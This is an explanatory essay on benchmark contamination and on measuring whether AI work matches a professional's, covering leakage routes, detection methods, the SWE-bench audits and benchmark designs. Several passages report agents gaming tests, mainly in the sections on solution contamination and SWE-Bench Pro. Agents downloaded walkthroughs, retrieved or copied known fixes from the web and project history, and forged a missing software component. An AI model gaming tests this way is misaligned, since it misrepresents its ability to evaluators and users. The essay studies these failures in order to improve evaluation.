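# Contamination-resistant benchmarks and the quality of AI's professional work

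## What does it mean to ask whether AI works as well as a professional?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Until a few years ago, most benchmarks for language models resembled school exams. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of questions in dozens of subjects. Researchers have since moved towards tasks that somebody would pay for, first in programming and later in fields such as law, nursing and finance. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes this progression and introduces GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks come from 44 occupations.

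These newer benchmarks are meant to show whether a model's work is as good as a competent professional's. When test questions, answers or close copies of them leak to a model during training or the test itself, its score overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. The design of a contamination-resistant benchmark makes such leaks unlikely, detectable or of little use to the model.

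### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a test of an AI system as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. For an exam question, the input can be a paragraph and the output a number. Professional tasks also require the model to open files, search, calculate and save its results. A language model on its own only produces text, so engineers wrap it in software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, called a scaffold (some authors say "harness"). A model that works in steps with such tools is called an agent. The finished work that the task calls for, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a 3D model, is called the deliverable.

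As Anthropic points out, a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. The same model can therefore earn different scores in different scaffolds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares crediting a model with gains that come from its scaffold to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. The paper still recommends testing the whole system, because that is what people will use and developers often don't disclose how it works.

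Benchmark-makers guard against contamination with a held-out set of test tasks that they keep private. To compare AI with people, they also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want those conditions to match the model's, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that present one and 305 that do not.

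It also matters which people take the test. Burnell and colleagues, who study general mental abilities, propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. For professional work, the comparison has to be with professionals, whose performance depends a good deal on how well they know the workplace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked at a small set of programming jobs from their own organisation, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. "As good as a professional" could refer to either group. On its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tells readers to picture a new hire or freelancer with little or no prior context.

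### An exam question and a board paper

An exam question about leases might ask whether it is cheaper for a company to renew its warehouse lease for five years at £385,000 a year, or to spend £600,000 now on moving and then pay £290,000 a year elsewhere. Rent is due at the end of each year and the discount rate is 6%. Renewing is cheaper by about £200,000. The question contains everything the candidate needs, and a program can mark the answer.

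In an invented example on the same subject, an operations director writes to an analyst on Monday: "Can you do something on the Northfield lease for Thursday's board?" The analyst has a mailbox and a shared folder to work from. An email from the finance director in March gives the new rent as £410,000. A letter from the landlord's agent in April gives £385,000, but only if the company signs by the end of June. The spreadsheet that everyone cites uses the floor area from before an extension. The head of sales expects the warehouse to be half empty within two years, while the operations director wants more space. A message copied to the analyst by mistake mentions that the company may sell the division that uses the building. The analyst also knows, only from watching earlier papers fail, that the chair never reads past the second page.

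This task differs from the exam question in four ways, all of which an observer can check without knowing how any AI performs. The brief is incomplete, since "something" might mean a page of figures or a recommendation. The sources conflict, and some are out of date but not marked as such. Nobody has written down the standards, such as the two-page limit or the need for discretion about the sale. No automatic check can grade the result, because a good paper could recommend renewing, moving or going back to the landlord for a break clause. Messy, high-context, judgment-laden work is work like this, where instructions are unclear or conflicting, facts are scattered over many sources, and competent people must decide what matters.

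Kwa and colleagues turned a similar intuition into a checklist of 16 "messiness factors" and scored their own tasks against it. Some factors fit the board paper closely. The agent must gather information it could not have known in advance, it has no ready way to check its answer along the way, and the instructions leave out part of what the scorers will count. Another factor covers products that could satisfy a request literally but still be useless for its purpose. The tasks in METR's two main collections, which are largely software work, averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimate that a task such as writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

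They also acknowledge as a weakness that they chose the factors partly because they thought models had trouble with them. Changes that make a task messier for people may not make it harder for a model. In one experiment, they took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the instructions vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, succeeded in 50% of runs, up from 34%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report". The agent often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This is only one task and an old model, but it is a good reason to define messiness by the features of the task, without assuming who will find it hard.

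Standard advice is to keep test tasks tidy. Anthropic tells engineers that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. This is sensible for a team testing its own product, since ambiguity in the task adds noise to the score. But a benchmark-maker who followed the advice for the board paper would state the page limit, attach the handful of emails that matter and say which rent is current, which would remove most of the analyst's work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that whoever supplies a curated set of documents has already selected the evidence, and that writing from a prepared dossier differs from searching an archive. Messier tasks can still be graded, because two directors could disagree about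 the recommendation and still agree that a paper with the March rent in its main table is a bad paper.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says AI is now as good as a professional may mean that it beats people on a test, that its finished work matches a professional's, or that it can take over the job, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The test claim is the easiest to establish, requiring only tasks that the model has not seen and a human baseline under the same conditions. It applies to professional work only as far as the test resembles that work, and exams often do not. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions and that such exams overemphasise exactly what language models are good at.

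The deliverable claim is about human quality, meaning work that qualified judges rate at least as good as a competent professional's on the same task. Testing this requires a professional's attempt at the same brief with the same materials, and judges who know the field but don't know which attempt came from the AI. The judges also have to examine the whole deliverable, which graders often fail to do. Hua and colleagues give an example from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, in which an agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 public tasks in the same category, a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass every test. Passing such a task is fair evidence that the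 agent can write a script that runs, but poor evidence that the records are reliable.

A model can do very well on tests and still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

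The job claim goes much further, and charts of test results often accompany it. METR's well-known graph shows time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how people share the graph to suggest that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference. It compares models with people who have little context, and its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and kinds of success that no algorithm can score. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that GDPval allows only one attempt at a task that is already clearly specified. A lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right document to write. The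 invented analyst's job likewise includes noticing in March that the lease will need a decision, and answering the chair's questions on Thursday.

Jobs also change when part of the work is automated. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of the institute's staff, who prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, following up on answers in live conversation would become the scarce skill, and people would spend their time on that. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American policy institute EIG, adds that firms can redesign the remaining human work, and that better automation can make it more valuable. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026, likewise cautions that AI can replace people on particular tasks without displacing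 the worker. Evidence that AI can do a whole job would therefore have to come from workplaces. An employer would need to hand over a whole role for months and count the errors, the hours of supervision and the tasks that people had to take back.

### Why leakage and realism are one problem

An examiner who suspects that the lease question has leaked can make a new one within a minute by changing the rent. To replace the board paper, someone must invent another mailbox of emails that contradict one another believably, then find professionals to write papers from it and others to judge them. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks averaged 14 years of experience, and each task went through about five rounds of expert review. The work took hundreds of experts, and Epoch AI's Ho guesses that it cost "likely millions of dollars". It produced 30 tasks for each occupation, five of which OpenAI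 published.

Realistic tasks are expensive, so a benchmark has few of them, and its makers reuse them for every new model. Each use is another chance for the tasks to leak. Developers may also be tempted to train on a small set of tasks that represents a whole profession, or at least to train towards it. OpenAI reported training an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did. Such training is not contamination as long as it excludes the test tasks and close copies of them, but part of the gain may still come from preparation for the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares the practice to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

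Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put difficulty and leakage into one formula. They write the power of a test item to tell the best models apart as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best current models. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become through leaks, close copies or training aimed at the test. φ peaks where difficulty equals capability, so an item that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. An item with z near 1 is also of little use. As c rises, only harder items still separate the models, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises at an increasing rate because so few people can do it. The assumption is plausible, though their data on the price of such experts come from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. A messy task need not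 be difficult in their sense, but it requires the same scarce experts. They also argue that hard items leak less than easy ones because specialists write them in controlled settings and few copies circulate, which helps somewhat while the tasks stay private.

Benchmarks can instead use verifiable tasks, whose success a program can check. New ones take fewer resources to make and can be graded quickly, but they are less realistic. Programs can also supply the reward in training, which gives developers a reason to target these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that a recent speed-up in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check. However, Kwa and colleagues observe that long, difficult realistic tasks often have success criteria so complex that people must grade them by hand, which can make a large collection impractical. In November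 2026, another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were also getting harder to measure.

Observers disagree about what the evidence from all these tests shows. Optimists, with OpenAI among the early ones, think models' deliverables are already nearly as good as experts' and that each new generation narrows the gap. Sceptics such as Epoch AI's Ho argue that researchers have been "searching under the streetlight", and that success on tasks tidy enough to test is a poor guide to how well models do the rest of professional work.

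## How do test questions get into training, and how can anyone tell?

Contamination inflates some benchmark scores a good deal and others hardly at all. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately contaminated a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after training on ordinary examples mixed with three full copies of each benchmark, compared with 42.5% after training on the ordinary examples alone. But *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), which examined six multiple-choice benchmarks, found that leaked MMLU questions did little for models' scores, while leaks from two other benchmarks generally helped. Discounting a score therefore requires finding out both what leaked and whether the model gained from it.

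### How test material reaches a model

Test questions most simply get into training through copies on the web. Developers train language models on text from a large part of the web, and people post exam questions on forums, study sites and dataset pages. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the correct answer. A model could therefore have trained on those questions, but the search doesn't show that any model did. Researchers can check directly for Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Olmo's training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic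 puzzles. The Olmo team, which had filtered its data in the usual way and reported ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error.

Benchmarks built from real work can leak into training data even if nobody copies the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming agents, consists of 500 bugs that programmers had already fixed in public code. The fixes are in later versions of that code, and release notes often describe them. A test that asks an agent to reproduce a published study has the same weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes such tests as especially exposed because the papers are very likely in the training data.

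Paraphrases and translations are harder to spot. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Much of this duplication is ordinary programming knowledge that happens to overlap with a test. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have done in their own work.

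Evaluators can also expose a private test by running it. To test a model whose weights are not public, they normally send the tasks to the developer's servers. The developer then has the prompts, any files the agent opened, and the agent's attempted answers. A contract can forbid training on this material, but the evaluator has no practical way to check. The reference answers usually stay with the evaluator, so running the test reveals less than publishing a solution would. But for a messy task such as the board paper, most of the benchmark-maker's spending went on the mailbox and shared folder, and the developer receives whatever the agent opens in them.

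An agent with internet access can find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination". It can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. In its own logs, CAISI found OpenAI's GPT-5 solving hacking puzzles by downloading walkthroughs that earlier competitors had posted. Agents also found one solution without going online, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

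Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this kind of leak on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish three levels: the search results may list pages that host the benchmark, a page may contain the question's wording or source passage, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. Only the third level helped reliably. The agent they studied most closely, Tongyi Deep Research, found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and got over 90% of those questions right.

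However, the number of leaked questions is a poor guide to how much scores are inflated. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues found was about 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. That estimate is rough, because they counted only three questions for which the agent found an explicit answer.

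### Practice without copying

Two of these effects can occur without copying. Semantic duplicates can arise independently, as with the nested list. A developer can also buy practice tasks of the same type as the test, sometimes from suppliers who also write benchmarks. The same experts might then write both sets from the same template, even if the sets share no tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues have the best evidence on how far such practice could raise a score. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. They then mixed in rewritten problems at a rate of 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Scores on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.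 Training on texts that merely resembled the problems in topic had almost no effect.

The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. For MuSR this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test before and after. The effect also varied, and on MBPP rewritten problems raised the score on the unseen half by only 7 points. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get better at one benchmark's type of problem while showing little sign of a wider skill. A model may also learn something useful from bought tasks, as an accountant learns some accounting from past exam papers. To find out how much, a researcher would have to test the model on work that the supplier did not help design.

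### Methods of detection

Developers most often check for test questions by searching the training data for runs of consecutive words that also occur in a test item. The rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is that a match is suspicious when shared runs of eight words cover more than 80% of the item. This method fails when the item has been reworded. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to their semantic duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies also leaves behind solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data derived from the test. Outsiders seldom have access to the training data, so they can only search the public web instead, which misses anything a developer bought privately.

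A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark-makers put into every test file. Developers can discard any document that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string probably trained on at least one such file. But people who repost a question often leave the string out, and the method relies on developers to do the filtering. A model that can reproduce the string also may not have trained on a particular answer.

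Recall probes test whether a model can reproduce details of a test item that it could not work out, such as the exact wording of a comment in the original fix. A verbatim answer is strong evidence of exposure. A weaker match could be a good guess, so it needs to be compared with results on items outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from a bug description, without seeing the code. They succeeded up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on projects outside it. The higher score on SWE-bench suggests memory, but the 53% shows how much a model can infer from a description. A failed probe does not rule out exposure, since a model may have learned from an answer that it cannot recite.

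Researchers can also use statistics to estimate whether a text was in the training data, a method called membership inference. One version, Min-K% Prob, examines the probabilities of the words the model rated least likely. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while a memorised text contains fewer. The method can mistake a cliché for memorised text, because a cliché is predictable even if that exact sentence was not in the training data. *Cross-Context Verification* notes that most models available only through a developer's servers do not provide these probabilities. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls the results "noisy and contested" even where the method can be used.

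Another option is to rewrite each old item, changing the details but keeping the difficulty. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the rewritten items. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes such a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic had found most of the questions and answers in its training data. Yet Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored slightly higher on 100 rewritten items than on the originals, so the leak seems to have had little effect. However, if the rewriting made the questions easier, it could have hidden a benefit from memory. Anthropic also found images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in its data, but it could not easily make equivalent variants and left the score out.

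For programming tasks, researchers can compare a model's solution with the original. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that successful solutions to its tasks differed considerably from the originals, which is evidence against word-for-word memorization, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the researchers' method and access.

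Of these methods, only reading the transcript will catch an agent that looks up an answer during the test. CAISI used a language model to search its transcripts and had people confirm the successful cases. Wang and colleagues checked their automatic detector against human labels on one dataset, where it caught 83% of explicit answer leaks with no false alarms. Commercial research agents often show only a final summary and a list of pages, which makes such checks much harder.

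### Comparing old and fresh items

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on questions published before its training cutoff (the date of its newest training data) with its scores on questions written afterwards. An early example is GSM1k, a set of about a thousand school arithmetic problems that researchers wrote in 2024 to match the older GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

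Suppose a model gets 72% of 200 old items right and 61% of 200 fresh ones. The gap is 11 points, with a standard error of

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 200 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2 to 20 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the leak could be worth almost nothing or a fifth of the test. The fresh items might also simply be harder.

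An older model can help show whether the newer model's 11-point gap between the old and fresh sets comes from leakage or from a difference in difficulty. The older model's training must have ended before anyone published either set, and it must have no internet access during the test, so that leakage cannot have helped it on the old items. If it scores 50% on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and the newer model's gap suggests leakage. If it scores 48% on the old set and 41% on the fresh one, about 7 of the 11 points probably come from difficulty and the other 4 from leakage.

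The correction adds uncertainty. Even if the older model scores exactly 50% on both sets, the interval for the leakage effect widens to roughly −2 to 24 points when the two models' results are treated as independent. Excluding zero would take about 300 items in each set. Since both models answer the same items, an item-by-item analysis can narrow the interval somewhat. Professional benchmarks are often too small for these comparisons. OpenAI published five GDPval tasks per occupation, so a single task moves an occupation's score by 20 points.

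The calculation also assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by about the same number of points. That assumption fails if the older model already gets almost everything wrong, because its score can barely fall further. The comparison will also largely miss the effect of bought practice, which can raise scores on both old and fresh items.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and a program runs tests that the model has not seen. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. Many of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. The 500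 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports the company's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one task, from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

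OpenAI had meanwhile noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct guess that Django added the parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then set GPT-5 to question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the task description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. One language model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 had not given away too much itself. All three models reproduced material from some tasks:

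| Model | What GPT-5 supplied in the published example | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's ID and part of its description | The exact fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's ID and the topic of the change | The file, the method, the four changed lines and a comment word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's ID | Details of the description and the complete fix |

The examples leave little doubt that these models had trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. But it published only examples, not a count of affected tasks, so readers can't use its report to calculate how much this inflated a model's score.

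The faulty tests make leakage more useful to a model, because one that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass where an equally capable model that has never seen it fails. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In June 2026 R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves about 22 failures. Mythos 5 must have passed some 60 of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. Memory would explain this, although a strong model might also guess conventional names. When Anthropic removed tasks on which the earlier Mythos Preview showed signs of memorisation, that model kept its lead over others however strict the filter, which supports the ranking more than the score itself.

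OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. For now, it recommended the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had also found leaks when it probed that benchmark, but they were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It also called for more privately written tests, citing GDPval as an example.

### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

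Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented its benchmark as contamination-resistant, with code that models had not yet seen. One argument was that some open-source licences require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms, which might discourage AI developers from training on it. But the fixes for the benchmark's coding problems were public. *AgentSeal*, an audit of their availability, notes that this does not prove models memorised them.

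Looking up answers during the test turned out to be a serious problem. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the known fix for 63% of the tasks it solved, mostly from the web and sometimes from later versions left in the project's history. When Cursor removed that history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently have solved most of the tasks without looking up the fix. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, while Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points. Epoch AI was already taking similar precautions with the older benchmark, blocking network access and deleting the later history, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

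*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that by June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its indices with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems that people wrote for the test. In July OpenAI also stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI objected to faulty tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unusable.

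*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, came out in October with 391 tasks fixed and 89 discarded. Whenever engineers corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text. The team also cut off the agents' internet access, after a leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub, the main public host for code, on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. Some agents that could no longer download a software component forged one, so the new procedure grades each solution in a fresh copy of the project that excludes forged components.

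On the repaired tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. Blocking the internet does not remove what a model learned in training, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models. Their repairs give some evidence that memory is not the main explanation for the scores. In one task, the tests expected an app's name without its ".app" ending, but the instruction didn't say so. No system tested on the original version solved it, but after the engineers added the rule, all five systems that tried it succeeded. A model that remembered the original fix could have passed without the added rule.

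## What would a contamination-resistant benchmark have to show?

Scale AI called SWE-Bench Pro contamination-resistant, but agents later copied many of its answers from the web. Readers therefore learn little from the label unless they know which kinds of leak the design prevents. Even a test with no leaks would not show whether AI works as well as a professional, because its tasks could still be unrepresentative of the work or badly graded.

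### Six designs

Benchmark-makers have tried six main ways to keep their tasks out of a model's reach.

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Copying from public web pages | Developers receive the tasks when their models take the test | Outsiders cannot check the tasks |
| A small public sample beside a private set | The same, while outsiders can see the type of task | Developers buy practice modelled on the sample | The sample has to resemble the rest |
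| Regular replacement of tasks | A slow build-up of leaks | Models practise between rounds | Experts must write new tasks, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Generated items | Memorising particular items | Developers practise with the generator | It suits only tasks that a program can write and check |
| An invented company with its own records | Prior knowledge of a real company | The records leak after the first use | Experts must write a whole company |
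| Work that did not exist before the test | Training on the answers | Answers appear online, or models practise on similar work | Professionals must do every new task |

Many makers of professional benchmarks rely on private tasks, such as the scenarios in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A public sample gives outsiders something to inspect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, of which 112 are public and 432 private. The questions are short, easy for most people, and grouped in families of four close variants. The team published or withheld each family whole so that no public question would be a near copy of a private one. They chose the sample to cover every category and level of difficulty, and models rank almost the same on it as on the full set (rank correlation 0.97).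 A model that later does much better on the sample than on the private questions has probably trained on the sample or something like it.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, entered Artificial Analysis's index in fourth place. The same model lost that place about a week later when Artificial Analysis updated the index's tests, as Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. Evaluators can link two rounds by running older models on the new tasks, but this adds to the cost. A participant in Epoch AI's discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed* accepts that tasks will cost more to write as models improve, but thinks it will be fine as long as people care enough about the answers. Lambert (2026) is less optimistic, writing in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's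 dilemma* that developers have a much clearer playbook for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks.

Generated items are the easiest to replace. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to write new problems for each test and work out the correct answers. Its 44 kinds of task run from basic arithmetic to puzzles whose difficulty rises steeply with size. Each kind has more than 10^15 possible problems, so a developer who trained on a billion of them would have covered about one in a million, too few for memorising to help. But the generator is public, so anyone can use it to produce unlimited practice problems. The method would work for the lease calculation from the first section. It would work less well for the board paper, because a program could change the rents and dates, but a model would soon learn to look for a later letter with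 a lower rent.

Inventing a company preserves more of the disorder of real business records. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes a test from Turing, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. Turing's experts created Cirrus Sleep, an imaginary seller of sleep products, with more than 1,100 files that include contracts, payroll, board papers and a year of staff messages. The accounts match the bank statements and the payroll matches the list of employees, but the experts deliberately left some discrepancies, as a real company would have. Weichsel calls the dataset "contamination-proof by construction" because nothing about Cirrus Sleep exists outside it.

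That was true before the first test, but agents running on six models have since worked through the files, and Turing offers sample tasks with expert answers on request. Turing can write files for another financial year or another company, which is an advantage over a benchmark built from public records. But it builds these companies to train models as well as to evaluate them, so a developer could buy practice material from the people who write the test.

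Work that did not exist when the model was trained gives the strongest protection against memorised answers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy game that came out nearly a decade ago. Models know a lot about the game, so the researchers also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026, and it won 35% of its runs at the hardest level. Its success with the older game evidently didn't come only from prior knowledge. But the sequel's hardest level is easier. The best human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original, so Astra's higher win rate in the sequel doesn't show that it plays better when it knows less.

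### Secrecy and outside checking

Outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is mostly private. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch found serious errors in about 42% of the original problems, corrected roughly 135 and dropped about 12. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from the handful of published problems.

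Public tests get more scrutiny. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that two University of Colorado researchers ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong answers in the official key. Stanford (2025) reports a similar check of nine popular benchmarks by its researchers Koyejo and Truong. They used statistics to flag questions that unusually many models got wrong, then had a language model explain what might be wrong with each. About 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had ranked third from the bottom and rose to second after the corrections.

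The statistical step in that method needs only a table of which models failed which items. A benchmark-maker could publish this table without revealing any questions, and outsiders could then ask for an explanation of the suspicious items. As another compromise, Epoch AI publishes complete logs of many of its own test runs behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs that collect text for training. The CAPTCHA should prevent accidental leaks, though a person can still copy the logs. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI shows only the logs for public problems. Makers who regularly replace their tasks can also publish the retired ones, so that outsiders can at least judge how carefully the team works.

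Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the private set. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, which made some of the models tested and the model that grades the answers. OpenAI's models came first and second, which makes favouritism unlikely, but outsiders can check the grading only on the public questions.

Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training on the same type of task. A published sample, or just a paper describing the benchmark, can show a developer what kind of files, instructions and grading criteria to order from a supplier. The experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues showed that such training can raise scores even on questions that never leaked.

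### Conditions for a claim of human quality

To show that AI has reached human quality, a benchmark needs tasks that the model has not seen and that fairly represent the work. Professionals should do the same tasks as the model, with the same context and tools. Qualified judges should grade the results without knowing who produced them. The benchmark should also show that the model succeeds repeatedly, count its severe errors, and report the effort and cost behind the results.

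The benchmark has to use tasks the model hasn't seen, because clients pay for work on their own problems. A model that can reproduce someone's solution to an earlier problem may not help with a new one.

A benchmark needs a fair sample of tasks because the choice of tasks can decide the result. Suppose an analyst writes 60 routine lease updates and 5 board papers in a year, and each group takes half of the working time. A model matches the analyst on 80% of the updates and 20% of the board papers. That is 75% of the year's tasks, but only 50% when the two groups are weighted by working time. Either figure is defensible if the evaluator says which it is. The sample is unfair if someone picks the tasks because they are easy to package or because current models fail them. A safer method is to list all the work done over some period and draw tasks from the list at random, before any model has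 tried them.

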